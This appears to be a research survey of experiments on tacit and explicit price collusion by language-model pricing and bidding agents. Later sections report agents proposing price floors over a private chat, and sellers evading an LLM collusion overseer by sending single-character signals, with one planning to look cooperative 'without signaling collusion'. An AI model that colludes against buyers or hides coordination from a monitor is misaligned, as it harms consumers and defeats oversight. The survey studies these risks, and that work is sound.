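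Lin and colleagues infer that the agents stayed out because they expected retaliation, but inertia may also explain it. Fifteen rounds after leaving a market, an agent no longer saw any figures on what it would earn by producing there, and its notes might just have repeated the advice to stick with the profitable product.

### Prompts selected for profit

A person wrote the prompts in all these experiments, but firms can also let software improve a prompt by trial and error. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested this with profit as the measure of success. Two GPT-5.2 sellers with the same instructions competed in four simulated markets. Another language model then read the records and revised the instructions to raise profit. Tian prohibited it from putting specific prices or secret signals in the instructions.

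After three revisions, prices fluctuated less and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level (p = 0.03). The same pattern appeared in four markets that had not been used to make the revisions. Total profit did not change significantly, but the colluding sellers divided it more evenly.

The evidence is thin, with few markets and only 30 rounds in each. The set-up also favors cooperation, since the reviser read both sellers' records, wrote both prompts and aimed to raise their combined profit. This is more like a software vendor serving two competitors than two firms each tuning their own prompt. Separate tuning could instead favor competition. When Fish and colleagues paired a P1 seller with a P2 seller, both charged more than the Nash price, but the P2 seller charged less than its rival and earned more.

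### Why the prices are high

Some of the high prices are mistakes. When P1 sellers charge more than the monopoly price, both would earn more if they lowered their prices together, so no strategy explains such prices. In their plans, P1 sellers also wrote more about keeping the price in a range that had been profitable, while P2 sellers wrote more about exploring and undercutting. An agent that stops searching once profits look good can end up with a high price without considering its rival.

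GPT-4's success as a lone seller is some evidence against this explanation, but the best price is harder to find when a rival keeps changing its own. Further evidence comes from simulated markets in which GPT-4 agents chose both how much to invest and how much to produce. All the firms invested close to the Nash level, but the leading firms held back production, and average prices were 12 to 32 per cent above Nash. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) argues that because the agents could find the competitive level of investment, they were not simply failing to find the competitive level of production. This is suggestive, but the investment decision may just have been easier.

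Models' habits in choosing numbers can also push prices up. In Lee's four-seller market, where the monopoly price is about 2.05, Claude opened at exactly 2.50 and Gemini at exactly 3.00, each in all 220 cases. Claude's price is the midpoint of the permitted range. Neither model had yet seen a rival's price, so neither could have been responding to one. If sellers start that high and lower their prices only until profits look acceptable, they may stop well above the Nash price.

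These habits explain sellers' opening prices better than their final prices. Gemini, for example, kept changing its price during the first 30 rounds. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices and costs by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs to guard against a preference for particular numbers. If sellers preferred a figure such as 2.00, their markups should have varied with the multiplier. Garra used the same three multipliers and found no significant difference, but with only seven runs per prompt at each scale, the test could have missed a moderate one.

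If sellers are showing strategic restraint, which means passing up a profitable price cut because of how rivals would respond, their prices should depend on how much they value the future. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that prices rose steadily with the discount factor in the agents' instructions, from competitive levels when it was low to supra-competitive levels when it was high. High prices also weakened once there were four or five sellers. Fish and colleagues' third prompt, which expressed a vague preference for early profit, had no such effect, perhaps because that is easier to ignore than a stated number.

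Responses to undercutting also give some support to restraint. Two of Lee's four models cut their own price in the round after a new undercut in 51 and 63 per cent of cases. Late in a run, GPT usually matched the cut without going lower. In Bichler and colleagues' experiment, agents of the Fish design wrote that a profitable cut would lower the rival's future prices, and then did not make it. When agents could see rivals' prices and full histories, 96 to 99 per cent of their notes dealt with the opponent, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when they had only summaries and could not see those prices. Hiding a rival's price makes restraint difficult, but it also removes a high price to copy, so this experiment cannot distinguish strategy from imitation.

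The models may also recognize this kind of market from texts they were trained on. Economics textbooks and antitrust cases describe it at length, and Fish and colleagues think it plausible that such texts, including papers like their own, influence how models price. In Lee's experiment, three of the four models used words such as "collusion" in their notes in 21 to 34 per cent of rounds, and the fourth did so in 0.1 per cent. Lin and colleagues chose a market with two goods partly because published texts rarely cover it, but the agents still divided the market.

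An agent can adapt to an unusual opponent more quickly than recall alone explains. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent of the Fish design with a simple rule that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a round without sales. From the third round on, the agent matched the rule's price exactly. Ties split the customers, so the rule kept making sales and raising its price until both sellers reached the price ceiling in round 21.

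An agent could know the textbook strategy, follow a habit and respond to its rival in the same run, and its notes may not show which of these determined the price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* points out that executives' reasoning can't be verified either. They may keep prices high through game theory or through rules of thumb learned on the job, and the authorities pursue tacit collusion by looking at what firms do.

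## Does it matter whether sellers share a model?

In most of the experiments described so far, every seller ran the same language model. Real competing shops may well use pricing tools from different companies, and economic theory does not settle whether this makes high prices harder or easier to maintain.

Copies of one model should settle on the same high price more easily and predict each other's reactions better, since each tends to do what the others do. On this view, a mix of models should lower prices. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) supports this view with a mathematical model in which consumers fare worse the more closely the firms' pricing algorithms are correlated. But if one language model tends to keep its price high and another tends to price near its rivals, a market with both could end up with higher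 prices than a market with only the second.

### Eleven mixes of four models

Lee tested these expectations in the four-seller market with a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek Flash, each the cheapest model its provider offered. Lee switched reasoning off for Claude and DeepSeek and set it to the lowest available level for Gemini and GPT. Four markets had a single model, six had two models with two sellers each, and one had all four models. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds, and the results below are from the last 50 rounds. The "expected" figures are averages of the results from the single-model markets for the models involved. Lee reports these averages for the index, and those for the price are calculated here.

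| Sellers | Collusion index | Expected index | Average price | Expected price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | – | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | – | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | – | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | – | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.10 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 14 |
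| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 1.71 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 2.46 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.27 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2.07 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 2.08 | 5 |

On average, Claude sellers captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopolist would have made, Gemini sellers 72 per cent and DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. GPT sellers, whose prices drifted above the monopoly level, captured none. The DeepSeek and Gemini results varied between runs. Half of the DeepSeek runs ended near the Nash price after a series of one-cent cuts, and four of the Gemini runs ended far above the monopoly price. Buyers were worse off on average with four Gemini or four GPT sellers than they would have been under a monopoly.

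Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. The index averaged 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the single-model ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Lee argues that the effect depends on which models are present, since profits were higher than expected in markets with Gemini and lower in markets with Claude but no Gemini. The evidence for any one pair is weak, because none of the six two-model effects remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The drop in the four-model market remains significant after this correction on only one of two tests.

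Prices followed a simpler pattern than profits. The average price was below the expected one in all seven mixed markets, though only barely in the market that mixed Gemini and Claude. Profits still rose in that market because Claude sellers alone priced below the monopoly level and Gemini sellers alone priced above it on average, while the two together priced almost exactly at it. Buyers there did about as well as the average of the two single-model markets. Lee does not test the price differences, and the largest ones involve GPT, whose prices were far too high in its single-model market.

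### Who leads and who collects

Gemini affects the market mainly through its first rounds. It opens at 3.00, above every other model's average opening price, and then lowers its price along with its rivals for about 30 rounds. After that, Gemini and Claude changed their prices in only 8 and 3 per cent of rounds, respectively. The price reached by then tends to last, and it is usually higher when Gemini is present. DeepSeek sellers averaged 1.51 among themselves but 1.79 alongside Gemini. Claude opens lower than Gemini, at 2.50, and DeepSeek's frequent early cuts pull Claude's price down further before it settles.

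The seller that keeps the price up does not earn the most from it. When competing with DeepSeek sellers, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average, six cents more than their rivals, and that was enough to leave them with an index of 0.59 against DeepSeek's 0.87. As expected, a slightly lower price earns more when all prices are high, but Gemini sellers let the gap persist. After round 30, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time.

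Across the six two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the four-model market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek (0.16 versus 0.12), so the ranking of the top two is uncertain.

Lee connects this to price leadership, an old theory in which one firm posts a high price and the others price just under it and take more of the customers. The results can be explained without the plan that this term suggests, because Gemini's high opening price cannot be a response to its rivals.

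In Lee's results, a pair of sellers earns more by using a different model from its two rivals. Against two Gemini sellers, the pair earns 0.87 with DeepSeek and 0.72 with Gemini. Against two DeepSeek sellers, it earns 0.59 with Gemini and 0.24 with DeepSeek. Firms that knew these figures could therefore end up in a mixed market, where prices are well above the Nash level, by each choosing the more profitable model. But Lee always changed two sellers at a time, so a single firm might face different incentives.

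### Sellers that never settle

Lee counts a run as settled if prices changed in no more than five of the last 50 rounds. Of the 120 runs without GPT, 102 settled, compared with 11 of the 100 runs with it. Among the runs without GPT, it made little difference whether sellers used one model or two, as 52 of 60 single-model runs and 50 of 60 two-model runs settled.

The GPT sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near their rivals' prices and adjust when the gap became too large. A GPT seller therefore moves a little toward its rivals' prices, the rivals respond, and GPT then moves toward their new prices. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices moving even against Gemini, whose prices settled in 19 of 20 runs when it faced only copies of itself. GPT also lost money to every partner. Its price tended to be above the partner's just after a cut and below it just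 after a rise.

An unsettled market is not necessarily a cheap one. Prices averaged 2.06 with Gemini and GPT, about the monopoly level, although they kept moving.

The ranking of the models is probably the least durable result. Lee expects it to go out of date as providers replace their models, and it is based on only one prompt. Not every GPT model drifts aimlessly, since the GPT-5.2 sellers that Fish and colleagues tested earned well above the Nash profit.

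### Unequal patience, data and size

Firms that buy the same model can still give it different goals and different data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested such differences one at a time in the two-seller market, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. The main model was an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. The prompt gave patient sellers a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient ones 0. A run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The researchers ran each pairing ten times and repeated some pairings five times with GPT-5-mini.

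| Pair of sellers | Average price, DeepSeek | Average price, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Both patient, one without the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| Both patient, one with 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | – |
| Patient seller and a trained Q-learning program | 1.51 | – |
| The same, with the program still learning | 1.58 | – |

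In theory, one impatient seller is enough to end collusion, because it will undercut regardless of the consequences, leaving its partner no high price to protect. Collusion between the DeepSeek sellers only partly broke down. In the run the researchers show in detail, the patient seller stayed near 1.65 and tolerated its rival's price of about 1.60.

Unequal data matters because a price cut costs the undercutter later profit only if the rival notices it. If the rival notices with probability d, holding the high price pays when

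δ ≥ gain / (gain + d × loss)

where the gain is the extra profit from one round of undercutting and the loss is the profit forgone in each round of punishment. When d drops from 1 to 0.5, the two-seller threshold of 0.40 rises to about 0.57 (arithmetic). When d is 0, no amount of patience is enough.

The detailed run with unequal data fits this account. The seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The informed seller first tried a higher price, but its rival did not respond, and it ended at 1.55. The most profitable single-round price against a rival at 1.60 is about 1.53 (calculated from the demand formula), so the informed seller was competing almost fully. Prices stayed above the Nash level largely because the other seller never changed its price.

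A difference in size had almost no effect on the final price, though the sellers needed 458 rounds on average to meet the stopping rule, compared with 195 for two equal models. The researchers attribute the high price to one model leading and the other following. The larger model held a steadier price early on and wrote often about avoiding price wars, while the smaller one experimented and then moved toward that price. A steady seller can help a market settle by giving the other a price to aim at. But in the detailed run the supposed leader finished at about 1.75 and the follower at about 1.80, so the larger model undercut the smaller one and profited from it. Both models also came from the DeepSeek family, which makes this a narrower test than pairing models from different companies.

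The results with Q-learning programs are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that language models and Q-learning programs cannot read each other's signals, and none of these pairs met the stopping rule. But the Q-learning programs had trained against other Q-learning programs, and Calvano and colleagues found that such programs lost most of their coordination even when paired with an unfamiliar Q-learning program. A thousand rounds also gives a Q-learning program very little time to adapt. The last two rows show the lower of the two sellers' prices in the final round, which makes the results look more competitive than an average would.

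With GPT-5-mini, the mismatched pairs charged less than the patient pair, but this is not clear evidence that differences weaken collusion, because all three pairs charged more than the monopoly price. If both sellers charged the average price, the collusion index works out to about 0.14 for the patient pair and about 0.96 for the pair with unequal patience. Unequal patience brought an excessive price down to nearly the most profitable one, as happened when Lee mixed Gemini with Claude.

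Sharing a model does not guarantee coordination either. Among patient DeepSeek sellers, coordination weakened as the number of sellers grew, though prices stayed above the competitive level. Three sellers averaged 2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price for three, but they may have settled on it because it is a round number. Four sellers averaged 1.63. Runs with five sellers never met the stopping rule, and the lowest price in the final round averaged 1.51. The researchers put the figures for four and five sellers at 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive (Nash) price, but they used the Nash price for two sellers. The Nash price falls as sellers join, and recalculating with the correct price for each group gives about 23 and 15 per cent.

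### Which differences weaken collusion

Prices fell most clearly when one seller had little reason or ability to respond to the other. An impatient seller has little reason to protect future prices, and a seller without price data can't punish a price cut it doesn't see. A difference in brand or size removes neither the motive nor the information, so it won't necessarily bring down a high price.

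Lee summarizes an experiment in which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) compared three same-model pairs with the three possible mixed pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used a market with two firms and two goods that Lin and colleagues had built. The mixed pairs colluded to a broadly similar degree as the same-model pairs. That market may make coordination unusually easy, because the firms' costs suggest an obvious way to divide the market, which two unrelated models can find without thinking alike.

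How a model tends to price varies with its provider, but it depends just as much on the model the other seller uses. DeepSeek averaged 1.79 alongside Gemini and 1.53 alongside Claude. A regulator who knows only that two shops use different models therefore cannot tell whether their prices will be competitive.

### When one provider advises both sellers

None of these experiments retrained a model on the profits its prices had earned. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, describe how retraining could make a shared model dangerous. Their argument is a mathematical model with two sellers and two prices, high and low. In their main example, a seller's profit per round is:

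| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 3 | 1.5 |
| Seller charges low | 3.5 | 2 |

A seller earns 0.5 more by charging the low price, whatever the rival does, so two independent sellers who each maximized the current round's profit would both choose it and earn 2. Cao and Hu instead let both sellers follow the advice of one language model. In each round, the model favors the high price with probability θ and the low price otherwise, and it favors the same price for both sellers. Each seller then receives advice that matches the favored price with probability ρ, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity. From time to time, the provider compares the earnings from each kind of advice, then raises θ if high-price advice earned more and lowers it if low-price advice did.

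Suppose θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.85. The sellers both receive high advice in about 37 per cent of rounds, both receive low advice in another 37 per cent, and receive different advice in the rest. High advice then earns a calculated average of 2.62 and low advice 2.38, so retraining makes the model recommend high prices more often. If ρ is 0.7, the sellers receive different advice more often. High advice then earns 2.37 and low advice 2.63, so retraining makes the model recommend high prices less often.

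The tipping point depends on how profitable high prices are. If two high-priced sellers earn 2r each and two low-priced sellers earn 2, it is

ρ_c = (1 + √((2 − r)/r)) / 2

With r = 1.5, as in the example, the threshold for ρ is 0.789, at which the two sellers receive different advice in a third of all rounds. Below this threshold, the model always ends up recommending the low price. Above it, the outcome depends on where θ starts. When ρ is 0.85, θ moves to 0.846 and stays there if it starts above 0.154, and falls to 0 if it starts lower. Even with θ at 0.846, the model sometimes recommends the low price, which makes the pattern harder to detect.

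In the provider's comparison, high advice looks profitable because the rival usually received it too, not because charging more helps the seller who does it. Any seller who ignored high advice and charged the low price would gain 0.5 in that round. The high price therefore lasts only if sellers follow the advice. Cao and Hu assume they do, citing research that people tend to follow algorithmic advice and noting that overriding an automated system takes staff time. They treat occasional random overrides as a lower ρ, but their model leaves out a seller who deliberately undercuts every high recommendation.

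Retraining less often matters because it reduces the effect of chance. A provider that updates after only a few rounds may happen to see poor results for high prices and push θ below the point of no return. Cao and Hu simulated 20 markets for each retraining interval, with θ starting at 0.5 and ρ at 0.85. When the provider retrained after every round, 15 per cent of the markets ended with high prices. The share was 70 per cent with four rounds between updates, 95 per cent with 16, and 100 per cent with 64. Longer intervals also make competition more certain for a model that starts below 0.154, so they do not in themselves favor high prices.

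Cao and Hu think real models probably start high, because business texts describe the rewards of coordinated pricing. They cite an experiment by Robinson and Burden (2025) in which models cooperated 98 per cent of the time when a game was framed as real business and 37 per cent when the same rules described an imaginary world. Claude's and Gemini's opening prices in Lee's market also suggest a high starting point, though neither result measures θ.

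The other conditions are harder to meet. Both sellers must use the same provider, and the provider must receive information about their prices and profits. Cao and Hu point to data-sharing defaults at Google and Anthropic, but the Anthropic change they cite was to its consumer terms. The provider must also train the model to give whatever advice earned the most. A vendor that tunes one pricing tool on all its customers' results fits this better than a company training a general-purpose model.

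The sellers in Cao and Hu's model also ask for advice without describing their past prices and sales, which Cao and Hu acknowledge as a limitation. In the experiments, that history makes up much of the prompt. Even if firms set a language model to give the most repeatable answers, as Cao and Hu expect, two firms that submit different histories can still receive different prices.

In the revised version of *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu conclude that using several providers makes the market more competitive, as do noisier advice and sellers who follow it less closely. Separate providers would break the link between the sellers' advice and stop a single provider from learning from both sellers' profits. Lee found that mixing models did not reliably lower profits, but this does not contradict Cao and Hu's conclusion, because Lee's sellers never had a common adviser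 that learned from their results.

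## Auctions, and markets where agents can send messages

Bidders can keep prices low without communicating. In an ascending auction, where the price rises until one bidder is left, a bidder can drop out well before the price reaches what the item is worth to it, and gain if its rival does the same in the next auction. In a series of auctions, two bidders can take turns, each bidding seriously in every other one.

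When several lots are on sale at once, bidders can leave lots to each other. Suppose two lots are each worth 10 to both bidders. If they compete for both, the prices climb to about 10 and neither bidder gains anything. If each bids on only one lot, each pays next to nothing and gains almost 10. A bidder who then goes after the other lot risks retaliation within the same auction, because its rival can start bidding on both lots too. Banchio and Mantegazza, whose work Fish and colleagues cite, showed that Q-learning bidders can also learn to divide the items. Bidders can also put messages in their bids. In code bidding, for example, a bidder may use the last digits of a bid to name the lot that a rival should leave alone. *Analysis of Supply Information, Code Bidding, and Efficiency* (2026) examines the practice in eNAM, India's online market for farm produce.

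Houde, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found signs of collusion among firms that empty latrines in Dakar. Prices there are 40 per cent lower in competitive areas than in areas where a trade association coordinates them. On an experimental auction platform, the firms avoided undercutting each other and tended to bid round numbers, which are obvious prices for bidders to share when they cannot talk to each other.

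### How the auction format matters

Suppose two bidders both value an item at 10 and meet in the same auction every week. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, neither gains if both bid 10. If both bid 4 and a coin toss breaks the tie, each gains 3 a week on average. Either could bid 4.01, win for certain and gain 5.99, but it would never profit again if its rival then bid 10 in every later auction.

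In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If two bidders take turns winning, the one whose turn it is can bid 10 while the other bids 4, so the winner pays 4. The other bidder could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 and gain nothing. The table compares the arrangements, using calculated figures and a selling price of 4 in each.

| Arrangement | Profit this week from cheating | Profit this week from complying | Discount factor needed |
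|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, both bid 4 and a coin decides | 5.99 | 3 | 0.50 |
| First-price, taking turns, cheating out of turn | 5.99 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Second-price, taking turns, cheating out of turn | 0 | 0 | any |

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two simple Q-learning programs bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to both. The programs settled on low bids in first-price auctions but bid competitively in second-price ones. In theory, bidders who take turns should instead find it easier to collude in a second-price auction.

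First-price and second-price auctions differ in the best response to a low bid. In a first-price auction, the best response is to bid one step above the rival, so a program that deviates from a low bid earns more by staying close to it. Banchio and Skrzypacz observed that after a period of such deviations, the programs settled on a low bid again, though not always the same one. In a second-price auction, every bid above the rival's earns the same profit, so a program gains nothing by staying just above a low bid.

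The programs' bids in first-price auctions averaged about 0.3, although they would have earned more if they had all bid 0.05. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* attributes this to the chance of winning against a rival that bids at random, which is 50 per cent for a bid of 0.5 but only 5 per cent for a bid of 0.05. The programs were therefore unlikely to try the lowest bids together for long enough to learn their value.

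Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidding programs keep only one score for each possible bid and no record of what the rival did, so they cannot retaliate the way Calvano's pricing programs did. Banchio and Skrzypacz call the low bids tacit collusion, but the bids come from how the programs learn, which is similar to the "bad learning" explanation for high prices.

### What bidders find out after each round

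In the coin-toss arrangement, a bidder that is told only whether it won cannot distinguish an unlucky toss from a rival's cheating. Five losses in a row would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time, so a cheat might escape punishment for weeks. Publishing the winning bid exposes the cheating at once. Bidders who take turns need less information, because a loss on a bidder's own turn proves that a rival cheated. A 2003 analysis summarized in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) lists transparency among the conditions that make collusion easier, along with few participants, similar participants and frequent interaction.

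But information can also show a bidder that breaking from tacit collusion would be profitable. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that first-price auctions became more competitive when the programs learned the lowest bid that would have won, which Google began to disclose when it switched to first-price advertising auctions. With that number, a program can calculate what any other bid would have earned.

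Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues simulated search-advertising auctions, which use a variant of the second-price rule, with Q-learning bidders that differed from each other. The auctioneer's revenue was substantially and persistently higher when the bidders had less detailed information about rival bids. The two experiments differ in auction format, bidders and the kind of information released, so they do not support a general rule for or against disclosure.

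### Language models as bidders

Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents into Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction, including the feedback on the lowest winning bid. Both bidders had the same constant value for the item, and each run lasted 300 rounds. The two prompts resembled the ones for pricing. In prompt A1, the researchers told the agents that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profits when they win, and in prompt A2 that higher bids are more likely to win. They did 12 runs with each prompt, and the data are from March 2024.

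A2 agents bid about what the item was worth and earned 0.6 per cent of its value per round on average. A1 agents often bid well below it and earned 11.5 per cent. Since one of the two bidders always wins, the auctioneer receives whatever value the bidders do not keep. Its revenue therefore works out at about 99 per cent of the item's value under A2 and 77 per cent under A1, so changing a single clause reduced revenue by more than a fifth.

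It is less clear that the A1 agents were colluding. At the average winning price, a bidder could have roughly doubled its profit for that round by bidding slightly more. The agents may have passed up this gain because they expected retaliation, but the auction experiment did not include the rewinding or response measurements that Fish and colleagues used for prices. A1 also directs attention to the benefits of bidding low, and an agent that followed this hint might bid low against any rival. A version with neither hint would have helped separate these explanations.

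*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* combines theory with simulations of repeated Dutch auctions in which a platform offers bidders a payout and changes it step by step until one of them accepts. The bidders gain if they all hold out for a better payout, and the theory gives a threshold for when they can sustain this without communicating. In the simulations, several language models obtained prices above the competitive level in small auctions, but behavior became competitive as the number of bidders grew. Some agents coordinated on an obvious moment to accept, while others waited patiently, in line with the theoretical incentives.

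As in posted-price markets, cheating is more tempting in a larger group. With n bidders in the coin-toss example, each wins one auction in n, so cheating multiplies a bidder's profit for that round by about n. The required discount factor is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.50 for two bidders, 0.80 for five and 0.90 for ten. These figures apply to the first-price example, not the Dutch auction. A larger group is also more likely to include an agent that accepts early by mistake, which would produce the same pattern without strategic calculation.

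The researchers say that, to their knowledge, their results are the first evidence of tacit collusion by language-model bidders. Fish and colleagues collected their own auction data earlier, but their evidence that the low bids were strategic is weak.

An auctioneer can also lose revenue without collusion. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) considers two firms whose bidding agents use the same model and never communicate. Suppose each agent bids 4 half the time and 8 half the time. If the bids are independent, at least one agent bids 8 in three auctions out of four, and the seller receives 7 on average. If the agents always bid the same amount, the seller receives only 6 on average, although each agent's average bid is unchanged. The researchers found the effect in real language-model agents and estimated that the gain to bidders is comparable in size to the price effects in earlier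 collusion studies. Despite the paper's title, this is not tacit collusion as defined here unless the agents respond to each other.

A bidder's instructions can also lower its bids. Paying 4 for an item worth 10 returns 150 per cent, while paying 8 returns only 25 per cent, so an agent told to maximize its percentage return will favor low bids more than an agent told to maximize profit. According to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, first-price auctions raise less revenue than second-price ones when bidders maximize percentage return, even if nobody colludes.

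### When sellers can write to each other

Talking helps human bidders collude, but only to a limited extent. In the laboratory auctions of *Collusion through Communication in Auctions* (2017), communication alone lowered prices by a small but statistically significant amount. When bidders could also pay each other, the item sold for about the minimum price in over 70 per cent of the auctions.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, let language-model sellers message each other but not pay each other. The experiment used a continuous double auction, the format stock exchanges use, in which buyers and sellers both post prices and can revise them. Five sellers had a cost of $80 per lot, and five buyers valued each lot at $100. In each of 30 rounds, the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks (the sellers' prices), and each matched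 pair traded one lot at the midpoint of their two prices.

In the standard version, every agent used GPT-4.1, and each seller could send the other sellers one message per round. The prompt did not say what the messages were for. Agrawal and colleagues ran ten sessions with messages and ten without, then varied the sellers' models and the pressure on them.

| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold, of 150 |
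|---|---|---|---|
| Messages (standard version) | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 | 43 |
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1 sellers, mixed buyers | $91.44 (89.57–93.22) | $603 | 53 |
| Three GPT-4.1 and two Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, mixed buyers | $89.37 (87.82–90.97) | $638 | 68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, mixed buyers | $88.63 (86.33–90.97) | $536 | 62 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 | 58 |
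| Messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 | 28 |

The last column is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing total profit by the average margin.

Sellers that could send messages asked for higher prices, and their asks became more alike over time. A second model, which read the sellers' private reasoning but not their messages, also found more intent to coordinate. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that communication increases collusion, but the evidence from completed trades is weaker. The average price was $2.81 higher with messages, but the intervals overlap. The sellers also earned less, so any collusion was unsuccessful. They sold about half as many lots, apparently because they held out for high prices.

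Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between the sellers' cost ($80) and the buyers' value ($100), as the competitive price. But with five identical sellers and five identical buyers, any price in that range balances supply and demand. A price of $92 could mean that the sellers bargained harder than the buyers, not that the sellers colluded. Price differences between the conditions are therefore more informative than the distance from $90.

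The choice of model made a modest difference. GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more, while Claude sellers lowered their asks more readily to secure trades. The mixed group earned the most, but the intervals for all three groups overlap. As in Lee's posted-price market, mixing models did not reliably lower the sellers' profits.

Pressure had the clearest effect on prices. In this condition, the prompt included a message from the company's CEO warning that management tracked the agent's average trade price and would decommission the agent if its margins were unhealthy. Sellers then traded at about $96 but sold few lots. An agent judged on its price per trade has a reason to hold out for a high price even if it ignores its rivals, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may have kept their prices high without colluding.

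The overseer, another language model, scored the sellers' messages for collusion. The prompt warned sellers that they would lose their trading license if caught. If the overseer gave the highest score, every seller's messages were limited to five characters for the rest of the session. Prices were lowest in this condition, though the design cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the limit. Some sellers kept sending single characters such as "~" and "↓", which Agrawal and colleagues interpret as proposals to hold or lower prices. One seller planned to appear open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing". When the CEO's message was added, the overseer no longer lowered prices.

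### Price-fixing that nobody asked for

Without a message channel, a seller can still signal through its prices, for example by lowering its ask by one cent to show that it wants to avoid a price war. If rivals respond only to the price, any resulting collusion is tacit. Once sellers exchange price proposals and act on them, the collusion is explicit, even if no person told them to collude. Even a single arrow counts as a proposal if the other sellers understand it as one and follow it. Code bidding is also explicit, because bidders use the digits of a bid to send a message unrelated to its amount.

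*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, an informal experiment published as a forum post, contains many explicit proposals to collude. The experiment used three buyers and three sellers, all language models, in auctions of eight rounds. Agents could see past trades but not their rivals' current bids, and each trade was priced at the midpoint of the matched bid and ask. The prompt told each agent to maximize its total profit. It also described an optional chat system similar to WhatsApp, without suggesting a use for it, and said that agents could stay silent.

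Agents from every major developer used the chat to propose minimum prices. One agent wrote, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle", and a DeepSeek R1 seller suggested a floor of 70 dollars. GPT-4o proposed that two sellers take turns, with one asking 70 to win the current round and the other asking 71 and waiting for the next. A Claude Sonnet 4 seller later congratulated the group, writing, "We've pushed clearing prices from 66 to 83."

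OpenAI's o3 model read the logs and gave each agent's conduct an "illegality score" out of 10. Across 13 models, the share of games scoring 7 or more ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 to 75 per cent for Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 was at 36 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 39 per cent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

The quoted messages are stronger evidence than the scores. The experiment was not peer reviewed, and the only judge was o3, which was also one of the models under test. Some high scores also went to deals between a buyer and a seller. In a version that barred sellers from messaging each other, Claude Opus 4 told a buyer that it would ask 40 if the buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52, and this earned a score of 9. Such a deal bypasses the sealed auction and may shut out other traders, but it is not an agreement among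 sellers to keep prices up.

The prompt may also have made price-fixing more likely. It supplied the private channel and described each agent as "solely" an "execution algorithm", with another system handling risk checks. An agent could take this description to mean that legal compliance was not its concern. The experiment did not test whether an explicit instruction to obey antitrust law would have stopped the proposals.

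## Copying a counterpart's language in human negotiations

Some language-model sellers that had a private channel used it to coordinate prices with their rivals. Messages can also influence the deal between a buyer and a seller, whose interests conflict. Psychologists have tested whether people get better deals when they copy the way the other person talks. In several experiments they did, but the groups were small, and in other studies similar language was associated with failed negotiations.

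### From copying to a better deal

Communication accommodation theory, developed by the psychologist Howard Giles and others, describes how speakers adjust their accent, tone, topics and words to the person they are talking to. People tend to converge, or shift toward the other speaker's way of talking, when they want approval or want to be understood, and to diverge, or shift away from it, when they want to keep their distance. Power also affects convergence. On the Watergate tapes, President Nixon's aides generally matched his style, but John Dean stopped doing so once he realized he would take the blame. According to the theory, convergence builds trust and liking if the listener finds it appropriate, but it may fail if the listener finds it patronizing.

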